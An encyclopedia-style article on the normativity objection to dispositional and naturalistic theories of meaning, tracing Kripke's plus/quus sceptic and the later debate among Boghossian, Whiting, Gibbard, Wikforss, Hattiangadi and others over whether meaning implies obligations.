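# The normativity objection to dispositional and naturalistic theories of meaning

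## What Kripke asks of a fact about meaning

The normativity objection is an argument in the philosophy of language against theories that explain the meaning of words through facts the natural sciences could study, such as a speaker's dispositions to use a word, the causes of her utterances, or the biological history of the mechanisms behind them. According to the objection, these facts concern what speakers do and would do, so the theories leave out how meaning bears on what speakers should say, or on what reason they have for saying it. The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised the objection in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a short book about Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Philosophers still disagree about what exactly the objection requires of a theory of meaning and whether that requirement is fair.

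In the book, the objection is one step in a longer argument that Kripke has an imagined sceptic make. The sceptic looks for a *meaning fact*, a fact about a speaker that makes it true that she means one thing by a word and not another, and concludes that there is none. Kripke did not endorse the argument, and he thought its conclusion intolerable. He presented it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes from the book. The argument is interesting because of the tests that each candidate for a meaning fact has to pass.

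### The sceptic's example

Suppose a speaker has added many pairs of whole numbers, none of them 57 or larger. Everyone has some limit like this, because nobody has done more than a finite number of sums, and 57 is just a convenient choice. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She works it out and answers "125".

The sceptic makes a strange suggestion. If she wants to use "plus" as she has always used it, she should answer "5", because by "plus" she never meant addition. She meant another function, which Kripke calls quaddition, or "quus" for short:

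x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Her record does not refute him. Some of her past answers might look like this, with the new question in the last row:

| Question | Her answer in the past | Addition gives | Quaddition gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 68 + 57 | none | 125 | 5 |

The two functions differ only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more, and she has never added a number that large. A longer record of answers would not help, because even after she answers 68 + 57, the sceptic can define a new function that differs from addition only for numbers larger than any she has added.

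She may reply that she learned to add by a general method, not from examples. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y marbles, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. But she has also applied the word "count" only finitely often. Perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it in the usual way unless it was formed by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. Someone who follows the marble method but quounts will perform quaddition. If she explains "count" through a further instruction, the sceptic will reinterpret the words of that instruction too, so an instruction helps only if something already settles what it means.

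Her answer "125" can be correct in two ways, and the puzzle depends on distinguishing them. It is correct as arithmetic because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone means by their words, and the sceptic accepts this. She thinks it is also correct as an answer to a question containing the word "plus" as she understands that word. Philosophers call this second kind of correctness metalinguistic because it depends on the relation between a word and what it stands for. If she had meant quaddition by "plus", "5" would have been the correct reply, although 125 would still have been the sum. Checking her calculation therefore does not answer the sceptic, who is asking which function "plus" stood for when she used it.

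### What the sceptic grants

The sceptic asks which fact makes it true that the speaker meant addition. She may cite any fact about her mind or behaviour. He lets her recall every sum she has done and every thought and feeling that went with it, and he assumes that her eyesight is good and that she calculates without slips. The puzzle therefore does not depend on memory being unreliable, though it resembles some older forms of doubt and is easily mistaken for one of them.

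Kripke dramatises the point by saying that even an omniscient God would find nothing to decide between plus and quus. As Miller, in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, reads him, the talk of what God or the speaker could know is a device of presentation, and the argument underneath does without it:

1. If she means addition by "plus", then some fact about her mental life, her dispositions or her social history constitutes her meaning it.
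2. No fact of these kinds does so.
3. Therefore she does not mean addition by "plus".

This is the usual reading, and Hannah Ginsborg is its best-known critic. In her view, the challenge rests partly on a real argument about knowledge. The speaker cannot justify the claim that she meant addition, so she does not know how she ought to answer to be consistent with her earlier use. But nobody can mean something by a word without knowing how they ought to use it to be consistent, so she means nothing by hers. Miller defends the usual reading against Ginsborg, and several passages in Kripke's text support him, especially the one in which Kripke says outright that the challenge is not really about knowledge. Both readings conclude that nobody means anything.

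The sceptic needs words to state his challenge, so he cannot begin by doubting what they mean now. He therefore takes the present meaning of "plus" for granted and asks what made it the case that the speaker meant the same thing by it last year. If no fact did, then no fact settles what she means by it today, since today's facts about her are of the same kinds as last year's.

Kripke's puzzle also differs from doubt about induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to raise a puzzle about induction. Before a chosen moment, say last midnight, a thing counts as grue if it is green; from that moment on, it counts as grue if it is blue. All the grass that anyone saw before midnight was both green and grue, and Goodman asked why such observations support the prediction that grass will stay green rather than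 the prediction that it will stay grue. Kripke borrows the word to ask about what a speaker meant in the past. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'*, quotes and examines the passage in which Kripke asks who is to say that the speaker did not mean grue by "green" in the past, "so that now I should call the sky, not the grass, 'green'".

Goodman takes it for granted that "green" and "grue" both have a meaning and asks what the evidence shows about grass. Kripke's sceptic does not dispute any prediction about grass. He can agree that it will look the same tomorrow as it did yesterday and still ask which word now applies to it. For the same reason, the appeal to simplicity, a standard answer to doubts about induction, is of little use against him. "She meant addition" is a simpler hypothesis than "she meant quaddition", but simplicity is a ground for choosing between hypotheses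 about some matter of fact, and the sceptic doubts that there is a fact here for them to be about.

The example of "green" also shows that the puzzle does not depend on numbers. Arithmetic makes it vivid because the series of numbers has no end, but ordinary words also apply to cases beyond their past uses. Boghossian (1989) writes in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that if someone means horse by "horse", there is no end of truths about where the word applies. It applies to horses on Alpha Centauri and in Imperial Armenia, for example, but never to cows. This holds even if the number of actual horses is finite, because the word would also apply to horses that might have existed but never did.

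The same question arises for thoughts. A belief that 68 plus 57 is 125 is about addition and not quaddition, and one can ask what makes it so. Philosophers use *content* for what a word means or what a thought is about. Some explain the content of words through the content of thoughts, and others do the reverse. Boghossian points out that the sceptic need not take a side in this dispute, since on either view a threat to one kind of content also threatens the other.

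### Two conditions on an answer

On page 11 of his book, Kripke sets two conditions for an answer to the sceptic. First, it must say what fact about the speaker constitutes her meaning plus and not quus. Second, that fact must "show how I am justified in giving the answer '125'", and the directions for what she should do in each instance must somehow be "contained" in it. If the second condition isn't met, the sceptic can still say that her answer '125' was arbitrary.

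Authors use different names for the two conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls the first the "extensionality condition" and the second the "normativity condition", and these are the most convenient labels.

The *extensionality condition* requires a meaning fact to determine which applications of a word are correct, in old and new cases alike. The name comes from "extension", the logician's term for everything a word correctly applies to. The extension of "green" is the class of green things. The extension of "plus" is a set of triples of numbers, in which the third number is the result for the first two. If a speaker means addition by "plus", the set contains ⟨2, 2, 4⟩ and ⟨68, 57, 125⟩, but not ⟨68, 57, 5⟩. Kripke's first condition implies this requirement. Addition and quaddition are different sets of triples, so a fact that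 makes it true that she means one and not the other must distinguish between the sets, including for sums she has never done.

A candidate fact can fail because it fits more than one extension, as her past answers fit addition and quaddition equally well. It can also fail because it determines a single but incorrect extension, so that the theory assigns her a meaning she does not have.

The condition does not require the speaker to have every case in mind, which would be impossible for a finite creature. Kripke sometimes writes as though this impossibility were the main problem, because a finite state of a finite mind would have to contain infinitely many answers. Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, thinks this diagnosis is mistaken, because it is enough for a meaning fact to fix a procedure that leads to a definite answer in any case that comes up. She seems right, although the sceptic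 will ask what makes it that procedure and not a quus-like variant.

So far the condition is only that some uses of a word are correct and others incorrect, and that whatever gives the word its meaning must determine which are which. Hardly anyone rejects this. Simon Blackburn, one of the book's early critics, held that no philosopher can seriously deny it, since an utterance would be mere noise if there were no difference between correct and incorrect use. Philosophers who hope for a *reductive theory*, an account of what meaning consists in that doesn't use the ideas of meaning, content or rule-following, accept the condition, and so do those who think no such theory is possible.

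The word "normativity" can mislead because it may refer to two different conditions. In 1989, Boghossian used "the normativity of meaning" as "simply a new name for the familiar fact" that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. In that sense normativity is almost the same as extensionality, and a theory that meets one faces no further objection from the other. Kripke's second condition, the *normativity condition*, looks like an additional demand, since he introduces it with "But further" and it concerns the speaker and her answer as well as the word and its extension.

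### The dispositional answer and three objections to it

The most natural reply to the sceptic is that the speaker would have said "125" if someone had asked her earlier. Her past answers don't cover 68 + 57, but she also had *dispositions*, tendencies to respond in certain ways if certain things happened. A fragile glass is disposed to shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Likewise, a speaker can be disposed to answer "125" to a question she never hears.

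Kripke turns this reply into a theory. In its simple form, *dispositionalism* says that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum of any two numbers when asked "x plus y?", and that to mean quaddition is to be disposed to give the result of quaddition. The account extends to other words, so that to mean green by "green" is to be disposed to apply it to green things. It is appealing as a reductive theory because it mentions only questions and responses. It also rules out quaddition in the sceptic's original example, since an ordinary speaker has no tendency to say "5" when she hears "68 plus 57?".

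The theory is stronger than the reply that inspired it. One can hold that dispositions help to determine what a speaker means without holding that her meaning something simply is her being disposed to respond in a certain way. Jackman, in *Answering Kripke’s Skeptic*, complains that Kripke passes from the first claim to the second and then attacks only the second. Kripke has three objections to it:

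- **Finitude.** A speaker's dispositions are finite, as her past answers are, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and so her dispositions cannot distinguish addition from a function that departs from it only among those numbers.
- **Error.** Dispositions include dispositions to make mistakes, so that if a man who always forgets to carry answers "28" to 19 + 19, the theory must treat his answer as correct for some other function, when in truth he means addition and has got the sum wrong.
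- **Normativity.** A disposition settles what a speaker will say, whereas her meaning something bears on what she should say.

The first two objections are that dispositionalism fails the extensionality condition in each of the two possible ways. Because a speaker's dispositions are finite, they leave several functions as candidates, and because they include dispositions to make mistakes, they pick out the wrong function. The error objection does not need the word "should", since it only requires that the man means addition and that the theory assigns him another function. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead groups error with normativity, which is understandable because making a mistake is answering differently from how one should.

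The third objection is the normativity objection proper. Kripke writes that almost all the objections to the dispositional account "boil down to this one", but its relation to the other two is less clear than he suggests. He may mean only that the problems of finitude and error both arise because the account fails to fix what is correct. A theory that solved both problems would then have nothing left to answer. But if the third objection is a separate demand, a theory could identify the right function in every case, for every speaker, and still fall short, and Kripke would need to explain what was missing.

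Kripke states the normativity condition in two ways, often within a few lines of each other. On page 24 he says that the sceptic's problem is to find a past fact that "justifies my present response", and also that such a fact should "tell me what I ought to do in each new instance". The first wording gives the *justification formulation*, on which a meaning fact must give the speaker a reason for her answer, so that it is not a leap in the dark. The second gives the *obligation formulation*, on which a meaning fact must imply what the speaker ought to say. Kripke moves between them as though they were one demand, but either can hold without the other. A driver may be obliged to keep to a speed limit that she has never heard of, and so have nothing to cite in defence of her speed when she happens to keep to it. A woman who looks at a calendar has a good reason to think it is Tuesday, but no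 obligation to say so.

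## The demand stated as an obligation: what a speaker ought to say

Kripke puts the obligation formulation most directly on page 37 of his book. Suppose a speaker means addition by "plus". The dispositionalist treats this as a prediction that she will answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke objects that she may mean addition and still fail to answer "125", because she miscalculates or something else disturbs her. Her meaning addition implies that she *should* answer "125", whether or not she will. He concludes: "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." Boghossian observes in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited* (2022) that philosophers have argued ever since about what this remark means and whether it is true.

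Used against dispositionalism, the passage yields an argument in three steps:

1. If a speaker means addition by "plus", it follows that she ought to answer "125" when someone asks her for 68 + 57.
2. If a speaker is disposed to answer "125", nothing follows about what she ought to answer.
3. Therefore, her meaning addition by "plus" is not her being disposed to answer in certain ways.

The inference looks sound. If meaning addition simply were having the disposition, whatever followed from the one would follow from the other.

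Kripke supports the second step on page 24 with an invented sign. Suppose a speaker means no function in particular by "\*", and suppose that determinism is true. Then for any two numbers m and n, there is a single answer she would give if asked for m \* n. Her dispositions with "\*" are as definite as her dispositions with "+", yet none of her answers is right or wrong. Liebesman objects in *The Normativity of Meaning* that determinism does not guarantee that she would answer at all, since she may be disposed to say nothing. One can repair the example by supposing that a tic or training makes her respond to "\*" exactly as she responds to "+". But a dispositionalist can reply that a tic is not a way of using a sign, though he then has to explain what using a sign is without mentioning meaning. He can also reply that someone who shared all of an ordinary adder's dispositions would mean addition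 by "\*". The example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already doubt dispositionalism.

The second step also has broader support from ethics, where many philosophers hold that no "ought" follows from an "is". G. E. Moore argued that, whatever natural property a thing has, one can know that it has the property and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Anandi Hattiangadi shows how to apply this "open question" argument to meaning. If facts about meaning are normative and no natural fact is, then every theory that reduces meaning to natural facts fails, including those that do not mention dispositions. Liebesman replies that the argument is no stronger here than in ethics, where it is disputed, and that it may show only that two concepts differ, not that there are two kinds of fact.

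But most of the dispute is about the first step. *Normativists* hold that facts about meaning by themselves imply obligations or permissions, and *anti-normativists* deny it.

### What kind of "ought"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) distinguishes two ways norms can be connected with meaning. Some norms would create meaning, much as the rules of chess create the move called castling. Others would follow from a word's meaning, however the word came to have it. Kripke's argument concerns the second kind, since an "ought" is supposed to follow from the fact that "plus" means addition. Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, doubts that norms of the first kind could determine meaning. A rule settles what a word means only if people take the rule in a particular way, and the sceptic can then ask what settles how they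 take it, just as he did with the instruction to count marbles.

Normativists also need an "ought" that comes from meaning alone, without depending on the speaker's wishes or on morality. If you want to make a hut habitable, you ought to heat it, but this "ought" depends on what you want, and nobody thinks it makes facts about huts normative. If the speaker ought to say "125" because lying is wrong, her obligation is moral and shows nothing special about the word "plus".

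Kripke's famous sentence gives them less support than it seems to. In full, Kripke writes that she should answer "125" *if she intends to accord with her past meaning*. This "ought" depends on her intentions, like the advice about the hut. Boghossian leaves out the condition when he quotes the passage. Verheggen suspects that Kripke never believed in an obligation that holds whatever the speaker wants. The first step therefore needs a defence that does not rely on Kripke's sentence.

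### Whiting's permissions and prohibitions

Daniel Whiting has defended the claim that meaning is normative in a series of papers since 2007. He begins with a principle both sides accept, that if "red" means red, it is correct to apply "red" to a thing if and only if the thing is red. He holds that calling a use correct means judging it against a standard, which is already a normative matter.

Turning correctness into an "ought" takes some care. It can't be that a speaker ought to apply "red" to every red thing, because there are far too many of them. One might say instead that she ought to apply "red" to a thing *only if* it is red. Read strictly, though, this implies only that she has no obligation to call a blue thing "red", and it leaves her free to do so. Whiting, in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?* (2016), avoids both difficulties with a pair of principles. If "red" means red,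 then for any speaker and any thing:

- she may apply "red" to it if and only if it is red;
- she ought not to apply "red" to it if and only if it is not red.

The two are equivalent, since a person may do anything unless she ought not to do it. Together they permit true applications, prohibit false ones and require none. In Kripke's example, the speaker may answer "125" and ought not to answer "5", but she breaks no norm of meaning if she says nothing. This is weaker than Kripke's claim that she should answer "125". It would still serve his argument, because permissions and prohibitions seem no easier to derive from a disposition than obligations.

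An obvious objection is that people sometimes have good reason to say what is false. Boghossian, who came to reject semantic obligations, raised it in *Is Meaning Normative?* (2005), arguing that a speaker who wants to mislead her audience should give some number other than 125. Whiting replies that the prohibition is defeasible. It counts against a false application, but other considerations can outweigh it. If calling a blue object "red" were the only way to save your children's lives, you should do it. Similarly, a promise can remain a reason to keep an appointment even when an accident on the road gives you a better reason to miss it.

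But a defeasible obligation must be more than advice about how to get what you want, so it must not lapse as soon as your wants change. Whiting argued for this in his earlier papers by comparing the use of words with a decision about whether to go out in the rain. If you want to stay dry, you ought to stay in when it rains, but if you stop caring and go out, you have done nothing incorrect. A speaker who calls a poor man "rich" to deceive someone, however, has done something incorrect even if she doesn't care about the truth.

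Verheggen accepts the contrast but denies that it reveals an obligation. The deceiver uses "rich" with its usual meaning, as she must for the deception to work, and says something false. If we criticise her, it is for deceiving, which is a moral fault. To find a purely semantic fault, we would need a false application of a word that had nothing else wrong with it. Verheggen imagines someone who points at a green lawn and says "This grass is red" just because she feels like it. Verheggen cannot see why anyone should criticise this speaker on semantic grounds. Whiting thinks that such criticism would not be obviously senseless, but this is weak support for an obligation. The general case against semantic obligations also starts from doubt that such criticism is warranted.

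Whiting also has critics among normativists, some of whom think he has picked the wrong norm. His principles prohibit exactly the applications that are false, so he treats the norm of meaning and the norm against asserting falsehoods as two aspects of a single norm. Alan Millar, in *How Meaning Might Be Normative*, distinguishes two types of correctness. A word can be correct because it is true of the thing, or because the speaker has used it in keeping with its meaning. Two examples that Whiting discusses show the difference. Mike sees a female fox, mistakes it for a male cat and calls it a "vixen". What he says is true, but he seems to have misused the word. Bekki sees a male cat, mistakes it for a female fox and also says "vixen". What she says is false, but she seems to have used the word properly.

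Whiting answers with an analogy from chess. Harry has dust in his eye, mistakes his rook for a bishop and moves it diagonally. He has broken the rule about rooks, though nobody would blame him, and nobody would rewrite the rule to cover whatever a player *believes* to be a rook. In the same way, Bekki has innocently broken the norm for "vixen". There may be a second norm, about what a speaker should do given her beliefs, by which Bekki did well and Mike badly. But that norm is derivative, since it requires what the first norm would require if her beliefs were true.

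In his latest statement of the view, *Semantic Normativity, Properly So Called* (2024), Whiting calls it a kind of pluralism. On this view, if norms of truth hold in virtue of what words mean, they explain further norms that concern speakers' beliefs, knowledge and motives. He argues that the alternatives proposed by Millar and by Indrek Reiland either lack motivation or do not compete with his account.

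The chess example shows that innocent mistakes like Bekki's are no objection to a norm of truth, but it can't show that there is such a norm. The rule about rooks is in the rule book, while anti-normativists dispute whether anything about the word "vixen" corresponds to it.

### Gampel and Verheggen: conditional oughts that belong to meaning

Eric Gampel and Verheggen look for a position between the two camps. They concede that what a speaker ought to say depends on what she is trying to do, but they hold that meaning is still more normative than ordinary facts, such as facts about the weather.

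Verheggen imagines a woman who wants to cheat her trusting grandmother, who is bad at arithmetic, and tells her that 57 + 68 is 325. The woman means plus by "+", and for her purposes she should say "325" because it is the wrong answer. An honest speaker who means plus should say "125". The meaning of "+" thus bears on what each of them should say, although they should give different answers. Rain, by contrast, gives you no reason to stay in if you don't mind getting wet, and it is raining all the same. But if no "ought" conditional on a speaker's purposes applied to her use of the word "rain", Verheggen argues, she would not mean rain by it. Such "oughts" are part of what it is for her to mean rain, but not of what it is for rain to fall.

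*The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises a doubt about this. A speaker might want only to say something meaningful, without caring whether it is correct, and it is unclear what the meaning of her words would then require of her. Verheggen could answer that the meaning would still affect how she should speak if she had other aims. But rain would likewise give her a reason to stay in if she wanted to be dry. It is hard to find a sense of "applies to her" in which conditional "oughts" always apply to speakers but only sometimes apply to people in the rain.

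Even if the contrast holds, Verheggen does not think it strengthens the case against reductive theories. The conditional "oughts" follow from the fact that words have conditions of correct application, so a natural fact that could supply those conditions would supply the "oughts" as well. Verheggen instead rejects reductive theories on the ground that no fact, considered in itself, can determine when a word applies correctly, which is a claim about the extensionality condition.

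Gampel draws a stronger conclusion from a similar starting point. In *The Normativity of Meaning* (1997), which Verheggen quotes, he writes that facts about meaning are "essentially such as to guide action" and have an essential capacity to justify the use of a word. A disposition can also help to justify an answer for someone with a suitable aim, but it would be the same disposition if it justified nothing. Gampel finds it hard to see how a capacity to justify could be essential to anything natural, and he infers that a naturalistic theory of meaning can succeed only if it is not reductive. His version replaces the "ought" in Kripke's argument with a capacity to justify, which brings the argument close to the justification formulation.

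The new argument has a gap where Gampel says that something is "hard to see". He needs a reason why natural facts cannot justify essentially, and it must apply only to reductive theories. *Meaning, normativity, and reductive naturalism* (2001) contends that there is no such reason. If Gampel's point about justification is good, it also defeats non-reductive naturalism, and we should then give up physicalism about meaning.

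### Gibbard's argument from "nothing"

Lying is a problem for anyone who tries to derive what speakers ought to say from what their words mean. The philosopher Allan Gibbard avoids this problem by deriving what they ought to believe instead. A woman who lies about 68 + 57, for example, still ought to believe that the sum is 125.

In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard defends two theses. The *weak thesis* is that claims about meaning imply claims about what someone ought to do or believe, by virtue of the concepts alone. The *strong thesis* adds that we can fully define meaning by combining normative and naturalistic concepts, so that each claim about meaning is also implied by some claim about what someone ought to do or believe. Both theses concern the *concept* of meaning. Gibbard holds that the property this concept picks out is a natural one, so he doesn't share Kripke's conclusion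 about dispositions.

His chief argument for the weak thesis uses the word "nothing":

1. One ought not to combine the belief that snow is white with the belief that nothing is white.
2. This holds invariably, and it does not depend on any normative principle that it would make sense to doubt.
3. We can explain this if "oughts" about what to believe are part of the very meaning of "nothing".
4. So there is reason to think that a claim about what "nothing" means implies an "ought".

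The second step uses "ought" in a sense that Gibbard takes from the British philosopher A. C. Ewing. This ideal "ought" ignores the consequences of a belief and the limits of our powers of reasoning. Without this sense in mind, the step may seem false. Suppose a demon will blow up the world unless you believe both things. You then have an excellent reason to believe them both, if you can manage it, but in Ewing's sense you still ought not to.

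Boghossian accepts the first step but explains it differently. That step is about two beliefs, not words, so at most it could show that the content of thoughts is normative. But Boghossian thinks the "ought" comes from belief, not from content. Plausibly, a person ought to believe whatever she has undefeated evidence for, and we all have undefeated evidence, in a broad sense of "evidence", that snow cannot be white if nothing is. This norm on belief explains why one ought not to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is, so we do not also need a norm on the meaning of "nothing".

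He adds a reason to prefer this explanation. A hope or desire can have the same content as a belief, but different norms apply to it, if any do. For example, you ought not to believe that it is sunny against all the evidence, but you may hope that it is. If the norms vary with the attitude while the content stays the same, it makes sense to attribute them to the attitude.

Gibbard tried to connect belief with language by treating belief as the acceptance of a sentence in the believer's own language. On that view, the norm of evidence becomes a norm about sentences. If you have undefeated evidence for something, and a sentence of yours means that thing, you ought to accept the sentence. A claim about meaning would then help to imply an "ought". Boghossian objects that infants and many animals have beliefs without having a language, and that adults form many beliefs when they look at a scene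 without accepting English sentences. Since these beliefs need norms that have nothing to do with words, he sees no reason not to trace all the norms to belief.

Gibbard's *Reply to Commentators* (2022) answers both points. On the first, he agrees that the combination of an attitude with a content, such as believing that snow is white, is what is most clearly normative. One can attribute the "ought" to either part, and he attributes it to the content because this lets him explain what a content is. He borrows an account of entailment from the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, on which saying that "I'm about to dance" entails "I'm about to do something" amounts to saying that if I ought to believe the first, I ought to believe the second. We can then identify the concepts *something* and *nothing* by their places in a network of such "oughts". The explanation starts with belief and then extends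 to other attitudes. To intend to dance is to intend to make true the belief that I am about to dance, so the relations between intentions follow from the relations between beliefs. Boghossian's evidence that snow cannot be white if nothing is white assumes an entailment, and Gibbard complains that Boghossian's account doesn't explain it.

This is a good reply to the argument from hope and desire, because it shows how norms on belief could identify a content that other attitudes share. It is less decisive about where the "ought" comes from, because one can also explain an entailment without one, by saying that the first claim cannot be true unless the second is. Boghossian can use that explanation and add that false beliefs are defective, which he takes to be part of the concept of belief. The disagreement is then about whether truth or "ought" comes first in explaining logic, and the example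 of "nothing" does not settle it.

Gibbard partly concedes the second point. He says that a belief without words could get its content from its entailments and its ties to observation, as a belief in words does. But this requires him to identify a belief before saying what it entails, and he admits that he does not know how. He calls the result unsatisfactory. Later in the same reply, he moves towards the view of Paul Horwich, who explains the concept of meaning without making it normative. Gibbard still thinks that there are two coherent ways to explain the concept, but he now sees more advantages in Horwich's. If Horwich's way is coherent, someone can apparently grasp the concept of meaning without accepting that every "means" implies an "ought".

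## The reply that correct use carries no obligation

Both sides accept that meaningful words have correct and incorrect uses, and for years most philosophers took this to show that meaning is normative. When Wikforss (2001), in *Semantic Normativity*, argued against Kripke's claim, she described support for it as almost universal, although it was still obscure what the claim amounted to. The usual ground for it is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *simple argument*, which goes back to Boghossian's paper of 1989:

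1. If a word means something, then some uses of it are correct and others are incorrect.
2. "Correct" is a normative word, so to call a use correct or incorrect is to say something about how one should use the word.
3. Therefore, if a word means something, speakers should use it in some ways and not in others.

Anti-normativists reject the second step. A packing station sorts eggs into large and small by weight. Each egg meets the weight standard or fails to, but nobody is obliged to do anything about an egg just because it is small. On their view, semantic correctness works the same way. Someone who calls a red car "green" says something false. Calling her use of the word incorrect only groups it with other false uses, and does not by itself settle whether she should have said it.

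Normativists answer that "correct" is normally a normative word and that we should read it the same way in semantics. Wikforss and Kathrin Glüer point out that dictionaries list both normative and non-normative uses. If so, the simple argument needs another premise, that "correct" has its normative sense here, which is what the two sides dispute. Examples of correct and incorrect use cannot settle the dispute, because the same uses of "green" would be correct on either a normative or a non-normative notion of correctness. A normativist has to say what a theory of meaning would lack if it had only the non-normative notion.

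### The liar who means addition

Boghossian's example of a speaker who wants to mislead her audience is the anti-normativists' main evidence. Suppose a burglar who is bad at arithmetic learns that the code of a safe is 68 + 57. He asks the bookkeeper for the answer, and she says "135". She means addition by "plus", and her lie depends on this, since she has to know the sum to be sure of avoiding it. Her answer is incorrect by the standard her own meaning sets, yet hardly anyone would say she should have answered "125".

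What she ought to say varies with her aim, even though she always means addition by "plus". If the owner of the safe has forgotten the code and she wants to help, she ought to say "125". If she wants to stay out of the matter, she ought to say nothing. So the "ought" seems to come from her aim. The meaning of "plus" settles which answer would be true, and she needs to know that whether she wants to tell the truth or hide it. "She should answer '125'" follows from "she means addition" only if we add that she wants to speak truly.

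Whiting would say that the bookkeeper has a defeasible obligation not to say "135". Hattiangadi objects that no obligation seems to remain if neither the speaker nor her audience cares whether what she says is true, and Whiting insists that the speaker still violates one, though not seriously. One possible test is whether the bookkeeper owes the burglar anything afterwards, as people usually do when an obligation to someone is outweighed. Someone who misses an appointment to help at an accident still owes an explanation, but the bookkeeper owes the burglar nothing. This test is not decisive, because a chess player who makes an illegal move on a kidnapper's orders also owes the kidnapper nothing, yet he has still broken a rule. The example of the liar therefore removes a reason for believing in semantic obligations, since we can explain everything the bookkeeper should and should not do without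 them, but it does not strictly refute them.

### Falsehood without a broken rule

Wikforss reaches the same conclusion by considering honest mistakes like Bekki's with "vixen". Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse and says "That's a horse" has indisputably made a false statement. It does not follow that she has violated a semantic norm, and Wikforss finds no further argument that she has.

The liar may seem different, because she does break some sort of rule. The philosopher John Searle proposed that anyone who asserts something must believe it and have adequate grounds for it. Wikforss replies that these are rules of pragmatics, which concerns how people use sentences, and that they hold because they make conversation go smoothly. Following them is also different from speaking truly, since a sincere speaker with good evidence can follow both and say something false, while a liar with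 bad information can break both and say something true by accident. If one replies that no sharp line divides semantics from pragmatics, then the claim that meaning is normative rests on a controversial theory, whereas Kripke used it as a test that every theory has to pass.

Wikforss also examines the condition in Kripke's sentence, that the speaker should answer "125" if she intends to accord with her past meaning. This differs from ordinary advice about means and ends. A person who wants to be rich should spend less, but she might win the lottery instead, whereas the only way to add 68 and 57 is to reach 125. Wikforss concludes that the sentence only states what adding is. If you intend to eat an apple and eat a pear instead, you haven't carried out your intention, but it doesn't follow that you have done something you shouldn't. Similarly, the sentence implies that the speaker who answers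 "5" is not adding, but not that she has violated an obligation.

Glüer and Wikforss later made a stronger claim, which García-Carpintero quotes, that internally related states or performances "cannot stand in normative relations". An internal relation is one like that between an intention and what would fulfil it. The claim is too strong, because a promise to return a book is internally related to returning it, the only thing that would fulfil the promise, and people ought to keep their promises. But the weaker claim, that a relation can be internal without being normative, is enough against Kripke, because his sentence describes only an internal relation.

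If Wikforss is right, Kripke was also wrong to think that his other objections to dispositionalism come down to normativity. She distinguishes two views about how meaning depends on use, where "use" includes dispositions:

- there is no difference in meaning without a difference in use;
- there is no difference in use without a difference in meaning.

A dispositionalist can hold that use determines meaning without holding that every difference in use makes a difference in meaning. Only the second view makes error impossible. It implies that Kripke's man who forgets to carry must mean something different by "plus" than a careful adder does, because he uses the word differently. A dispositionalist who rejects this view must explain which differences in use matter to meaning, and Wikforss admits that this may be hard to do in purely natural terms. But the difficulty is in getting the extension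 of "plus" right, which doesn't involve any "ought". She concludes that this objection to reductive theories fails, not that the theories succeed.

### Where obligations about words come from

Hattiangadi set out her case in a paper of 2006 and in the book *Oughts and Thoughts* (2007). She thinks the slogan that meaning is normative runs together two principles, which Ginsborg (2010), in a review of *Oughts and Thoughts*, states more or less as follows. If a speaker means green by "green", then for any thing:

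- *Normativity*: she ought to apply "green" to it if and only if it is green;
- *Norm-Relativity*: she applies "green" to it "correctly" if and only if it is green.

Hattiangadi accepts the second principle and calls it anodyne. In her view, "correctly" here stands in for "refers to", "denotes" or "is true of" when we do not want to say which. Truth and reference are not normative notions, so the principle has no consequences for what anyone should do.

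She has several arguments against the first principle. One is that nobody can apply "green" to every green thing, which is why Whiting replaced the principle with permissions and prohibitions. Another concerns Matilda, who lies by saying "My house is on fire". Given what she wants, Matilda ought to apply "is on fire" to a house that is not on fire, yet she still means on fire by it. Elugardo, in a review of *Oughts and Thoughts*, answers that this "ought" comes from Matilda's plan and that she has no semantic obligation to apply the phrase to her house, so the example does not contradict a principle about semantic obligations. That is a fair logical point, but it gives us no reason to believe that semantic obligations exist.

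Hattiangadi's third argument is that no rule can both prescribe what a speaker does and determine what her word means. To determine the meaning of "table", a rule has to cover every table, but a speaker cannot obey a rule that requires her to apply the word to every table. She can obey a rule that requires her to apply it *only* to tables, but that rule does not establish that the word is true of all of them. Elugardo finds this argument unassailable. It seems to work against obligations but not against Whiting's permissions. If a speaker may apply "table" to a thing exactly when it is a table, then she may apply it to all tables and nothing else, and she can follow this principle without having to apply the word to every table.

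Elugardo proposes a different principle, on which a speaker who means green by "green" ought to ensure that she applies the word only to green things. He adds that a competent speaker who recognises what she means will be moved to comply, whatever else she wants. A sceptic could then say that no natural fact guarantees such a motive. But Matilda is competent, knows what "on fire" means and says it of a house that is not on fire. Elugardo would have to say that she feels some motivation to tell the truth and resists it, but a practised liar may feel none.

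*Normativity and correctness*, a normativist reply to Hattiangadi from 2008, relies on a distinction like Millar's between using a term correctly and applying it truthfully. On this account, the explanations of meaning that speakers accept, such as that a bachelor is an unmarried man, are rules for using words, and they bind every speaker because following them is part of speaking the language. But Wikforss's point about adding applies here too. If following the rule is part of speaking the language, someone who does not follow it is not speaking that language, and we need a further reason to say that she ought to speak it.

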